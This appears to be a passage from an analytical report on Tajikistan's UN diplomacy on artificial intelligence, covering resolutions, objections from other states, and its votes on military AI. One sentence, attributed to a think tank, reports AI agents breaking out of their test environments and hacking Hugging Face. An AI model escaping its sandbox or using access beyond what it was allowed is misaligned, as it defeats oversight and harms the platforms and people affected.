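Tajikistan could point to the seminars and partnerships in the text as practical results, but that answer holds only if they take place, and the 2025 resolution had already encouraged most of them without creating a day. The American position is also open to objection, because at the same meeting the United States joined the consensus on a Syrian proposal for a day honouring women who search for missing persons. Its delegate said the country generally opposes new days but that Syria's situation was unique. The United States therefore accepts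 that a symbolic day is sometimes worthwhile, and it disagrees with Tajikistan about whether AI warrants one.

The United States' opposition had also hardened. In July 2025, at the meeting that adopted the Central Asia resolution, it had complained about duplicative theme days when discussing a day for landlocked developing countries, according to the United Nations press release. It dissociated itself from that whole resolution but let it pass without a vote.

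### The 2030 Agenda and the Pact for the Future

In July 2025 the United States also dissociated itself from the paragraph of the Central Asia resolution that reaffirms the 2030 Agenda, which it called incompatible with American sovereignty. Its delegate explained this objection more fully in August 2026, when opposing Kazakhstan's proposed AI day. The delegate argued that the Sustainable Development Goals are "a soft form of global governance" because governments repeat them in successive resolutions until they become a standard for judging national policy, without national legislatures having to approve them first. This argument has some force because diplomats do reuse agreed language.

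The US delegate also told the August meeting that Assembly resolutions are not binding and do not change international law. If so, a reference to the 2030 Agenda can put political pressure on the United States but cannot legally restrict it. The United States had tied AI to the Agenda's goals in its own 2024 resolution, so it has since reversed its position.

The Sustainable Development Goals are central to Tajikistan's resolutions. Rahmon first proposed an AI resolution as a way to speed up progress on the goals, and Tajikistan cites them as its reason for asking richer countries to help. If it dropped the reference to satisfy Washington, it would lose much of its argument. Paraguay dealt with the same concern more easily in August 2026 by voting for the AI day and putting on record that the 2030 Agenda is voluntary.

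Argentina objects mainly to the Pact for the Future, which it refused to join. In July 2025 it welcomed the Central Asia resolution, dissociated itself from the Pact and repeated that the 2030 Agenda is not binding. In August 2026 it thanked the negotiators of the AI day resolution but dissociated itself from three paragraphs of the preamble, restating its position on the Pact. Its delegate favoured innovation and leaving each state room to govern AI according to its own priorities.

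A government that rejected the Pact has good reason to keep objecting, because if it stayed silent, the Pact's wording could be reused as if everyone had accepted it. Tajikistan's ambassador named the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, as one of the foundations of the new resolution. The two governments differ little on substance. The Central Asia resolution says several times that countries should follow their own priorities, and the 2025 text takes from the Compact only a list of things to share, such as open models and training data, with no rules attached.

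### Whether the Dushanbe centre would duplicate others

The US had raised a more specific objection in July 2025, when its delegate opposed setting up the Dushanbe centre, called it duplicative and declined to support its costs. The UN's summary does not specify which bodies the delegate thought the centre would duplicate.

The centre could duplicate the work of the Astana Hub in Kazakhstan and the High-Technology Park of Kyrgyzstan, both mentioned in the resolution, or of the UN agencies that the resolution asks to help design training programmes. Tajikistan's delegate gave the centre five jobs, and two of them could easily overlap with what these bodies do: running education programmes with support for start-ups, and working with international partners. A shared network of data centres and common systems for monitoring AI are harder to find elsewhere, because a national technology park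 has no authority over neighbouring countries. If the centre kept to those regional jobs, it could better answer the objection that it duplicates existing work. But it would need the other four governments to give it data, money and some say over their policies, and they did not commit to any of this by sponsoring the resolution.

The United States refused to pay for the initiative, although the Assembly had only "noted" it and committed no money. The refusal still made sense as a precaution, because a mention in a UN text helps a project ask for UN or donor funds later.

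The centre did not yet exist in September 2025, when Rahmon was still telling the Assembly that it would be advisable to create one. It is unclear whether it has opened since, who would pay for it, or what it does. The status of the metrics that the five governments were supposed to develop under paragraph 2 is also unclear.

It is also unclear whether any UN agency has acted on the 2025 invitation to help with capacity-building. When introducing the second resolution, Tajikistan's ambassador cited the first as a foundation but reported no programme, partnership or funding that had come from it. This is weak evidence that no agency has acted, because such speeches are short and mostly about the new text. Still, the speech was a natural occasion to mention a success, and Tajikistan was asking the Assembly to issue nearly the same invitation again.

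Tajik media also present domestic policies alongside the resolutions. Pressa.tj lists the national AI strategy to 2040, a newly created Agency for Innovation and Digital Technologies under the president, and the official naming of 2025 to 2030 as years of the digital economy and innovation. It also reports a target of raising access to fixed internet to 80% of the population within three years. Neither the agency nor the internet target depends on a UN resolution, and better connections at home would help Tajik users of AI more than an international day could.

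Follow-up to the International Day resolution has so far been diplomatic. In September 2026, Khovar reported that the resolution had been presented at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include all five Central Asian states. The first observance is due on 31 August 2027.

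## Tajikistan's position in other international talks on AI

Tajikistan's own resolutions avoid most of the questions governments disagree about, so they reveal little about where it stands on them. Its responses to other governments' texts are a better guide. Since 2025, those have included a Russian draft on AI governance, several resolutions on military AI, and texts on a UN scientific panel on AI.

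Much of the disagreement is about how large a role the UN should have. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University blog post, describes how the United States and China took opposite positions at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Small states can't easily stay out of the argument, since AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Debate, up from five four years earlier.

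### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, a month after adopting the Central Asia resolution, the Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts write a yearly report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Dialogue is a forum for policy discussion.

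*General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a UN press release on the meeting, mentions no Tajik statement on AI. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries that includes Tajikistan, and asked for strong capacity-building and the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. Tajikistan makes much the same argument in its own resolutions and may have had nothing to add, but a statement for so many governments is weak evidence of any one member's views.

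The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the list, Andrei Neznamov.

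Tajikistan was not one of those four states, so it either voted yes or did not vote. A yes vote is somewhat more likely, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports no Tajik statement at this meeting either.

Even if Tajikistan's yes vote were confirmed, it would not place the country on China's or Russia's side, because the European Union also welcomed the panel, speaking for Australia, Canada, South Korea and others as well. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Tajikistan would presumably want the same. But the panel's work also covers dangers that Tajikistan left out of its 2025 resolution. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel had by September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their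 test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

Kazakhstan has been more explicit. *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, Digital Watch's partly machine-generated summary of the opening day of the September 2025 General Debate, lists Kazakhstan among the supporters of the panel and the Dialogue. Uzbekistan proposed a new mechanism for sharing AI models in healthcare, education and culture. The summary mentions Tajikistan only for its warning about cybercrime. However, it omits Rahmon's remarks that day about the Dushanbe centre, so it may also have missed something he said about the panel.

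### Russia's draft on AI governance

In late November 2026, a Russian draft on AI governance divided the Assembly much more sharply. The Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Russian media reported 42 abstentions, but 47 is probably right because it puts turnout at 183 states, about the same as in other votes at that meeting.

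The draft has 13 paragraphs. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* ("UN General Assembly committee approves Russian draft resolution on AI", 2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it would take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue in talks between governments, and affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. It also calls for:

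- technology transfer and more technological capacity in developing countries;
- the preservation of cultural and linguistic diversity;
- stronger "digital sovereignty", which usually means a state's control over its own data and digital infrastructure;
- a narrower digital divide.

Another paragraph is about respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, a principle also in the US-led 2024 resolution. Like both 2024 resolutions and Tajikistan's 2025 text, the draft leaves out military uses.

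Western governments objected mostly to how the draft would affect other UN work. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. The United States objected more to the substance, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably referring at least partly to open-source AI, because Russia said other delegations had accused it of paying too much attention to that.

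Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most disputed provisions and had not set out to split the consensus on AI. He attributed the opposition instead to states that did not want the text to prioritize help for developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. The first motive is hard to believe of the Europeans, most of whom had sponsored China's 2024 resolution on that kind of help. The second is more plausible, at least for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

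Tajikistan did not co-sponsor the draft. *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* ("Deputy UN envoy: Russia secures adoption of AI resolution", 2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists only Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as Russia's co-sponsors. None of the other four Central Asian states co-sponsored it either. Three of the five, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, are Russia's military allies, so this is a small sign of distance from Russia, although most of the states that voted for the draft did not co-sponsor it.

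It is unclear how any of the five voted. Mexico voted yes, and the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the others that did. Tajikistan had reasons to vote yes, since its 2025 resolution also calls for technology transfer and supports a central role for the UN in development cooperation, but it also had a reason to abstain, because its diplomats needed Western goodwill for the Dushanbe centre. Zambia abstained, saying that poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

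The committee's approval is not final. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Assembly has voted.

### Votes on military AI

Tajikistan's record is clearest on military AI, which its own resolutions exclude. In the autumn of 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, took recorded votes on two drafts about it.

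The Netherlands and South Korea led the broader draft, on what military AI means for international peace and security. It encourages states to work on the technology's opportunities and dangers, and it sets up informal talks in Geneva. The committee approved it on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, after voting separately on 14 of its paragraphs. According to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), Tajikistan voted for all 14 paragraphs and for the whole text. China did the same. Russia voted against eight of the paragraphs, abstained on the other six and voted against the whole text.

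Mexico led the narrower draft, on AI in the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. Under it, the Assembly would demand human control and oversight of those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. Tajikistan voted for the text as a whole and for operative paragraph 4, but did not vote on a disputed paragraph of the preamble.

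That vote is harder to explain as going along with the majority, since more than a quarter of those voting did not support the text. But it may reflect Tajikistan's view of nuclear weapons more than its view of AI. On the same day, Tajikistan voted for three general texts on nuclear disarmament that Russia opposed, and all five Central Asian states belong to a treaty that makes the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

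The full Assembly later adopted both texts, by 167 votes to 5 and 118 to 9. It also adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In it, the Assembly calls on the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list Tajikistan among the 13 states that opposed the resolution or abstained. Only 16 member states did not vote, so Tajikistan very probably voted yes.

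The table compares Tajikistan's choices with those of the three largest powers. For the two First Committee drafts, it gives the votes on each text as a whole.

| Text | Tajikistan | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (committee, November 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command (committee, October 2025) | Yes | No | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons (full Assembly, 2025) | Yes or did not vote | No | Abstained | No |
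| Members of the scientific panel (full Assembly, February 2026) | Yes or did not vote | Yes or did not vote | Yes or did not vote | No |
| Russia's draft on AI governance (committee, November 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2025, Tajikistan supported a UN resolution on military AI that both Russia and the United States opposed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. Its delegation said the new one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology.

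Tajikistan's neighbours voted in much the same way. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan supported both committee drafts as a whole, and Kazakhstan co-sponsored the one on nuclear command. Turkmenistan is not listed as voting on either. Of the five countries, only Tajikistan and Kazakhstan took part in all the paragraph votes on the broader draft, so Tajikistan's delegation was at least following the draft, though it sponsored neither text.

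### Statements in regional organisations

Tajikistan has used regional meetings mainly to publicise its own initiatives. In September 2026 it presented the International Day resolution in Prague, at the yearly economic and environmental meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. According to Khovar, its OSCE ambassador, Manuchehr Jobir, said the resolution continued Rahmon's consistent policy on AI and its responsible use, and would be a good basis for cooperation and exchanging best practice. In Khovar's account, he said nothing controversial and did not address who should set rules for AI or whether any should be binding.

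Tajikistan also belongs to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics. At the August 2025 meeting that created the scientific panel, Tajikistan's delegate introduced a text on cooperation between the UN and the CIS, describing it as a technical update of one the Assembly adopts every two years. Tajikistan held the rotating CIS chair that year. The text passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against it and complained of duplication, as it had about the Dushanbe centre a month earlier. Introducing the text shows that Tajikistan is willing to speak for the CIS at the UN, but reveals little about its position on AI.

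Tajikistan belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes Russia and China. Its members adopt declarations by consensus, so a joint position on AI would show what Tajikistan could accept, but not what it had asked for. Joining a Chinese-led AI organisation would be clearer evidence of its preferences, because each government decides for itself whether to join. It is unclear whether Tajikistan has joined one.

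### Small-state diplomacy or alignment with Russia and China

Tajikistan's position can plausibly be read in two ways. One is that Tajikistan, a small, poor state, wants standing and aid, and sponsors texts that almost everyone can accept. The other is that it sides with Russia and China on who should govern AI. Both governments want the UN to have a central role and emphasize sovereignty and technology transfer more than detailed safeguards.

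The evidence for alignment comes mostly from Tajikistan's own texts and their supporters. The Central Asia resolution draws more on China's 2024 text than on the American one. Russia and China sponsored both of Tajikistan's resolutions, while the United States objected to both. But a developing country with no ties to Beijing could want the same things. India and Brazil also sponsored the Central Asia resolution, and the European Union also wants the UN to do more on AI. The American objections reflect a change in US policy more than they reflect Tajikistan's policy.

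The votes on military AI are evidence against Tajikistan's alignment with Russia, which opposed all three texts. Tajikistan voted for two of them and very probably for the third. The votes are less useful for judging its relations with China, because the two countries voted alike on the broader text and Tajikistan was only somewhat more supportive of the one on nuclear command. Nor do they establish Tajikistan's position on civilian AI, since a government can want the UN to discuss AI weapons and still agree with Russia about who should govern civilian uses.

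The small-state explanation fits more of the evidence, including Tajikistan's co-sponsorship of both 2024 resolutions, its votes with large majorities, its absence from Russia's short list of co-sponsors and the bland presentation in Prague. That is partly because almost any vote with the majority is consistent with it. Both explanations could be partly true. A state that needs aid has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Russia and China, and to avoid AI disputes that would force it to choose between them and Western donors.

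Russia's draft is the most direct test so far of whether Tajikistan aligns with Russia on AI, because it concerns civilian AI and the Assembly is closely divided over it. A Tajik vote against it, or an abstention, would be strong evidence against alignment. A yes vote would be much weaker evidence for alignment, because Brazil, India and Mexico also voted yes in committee.
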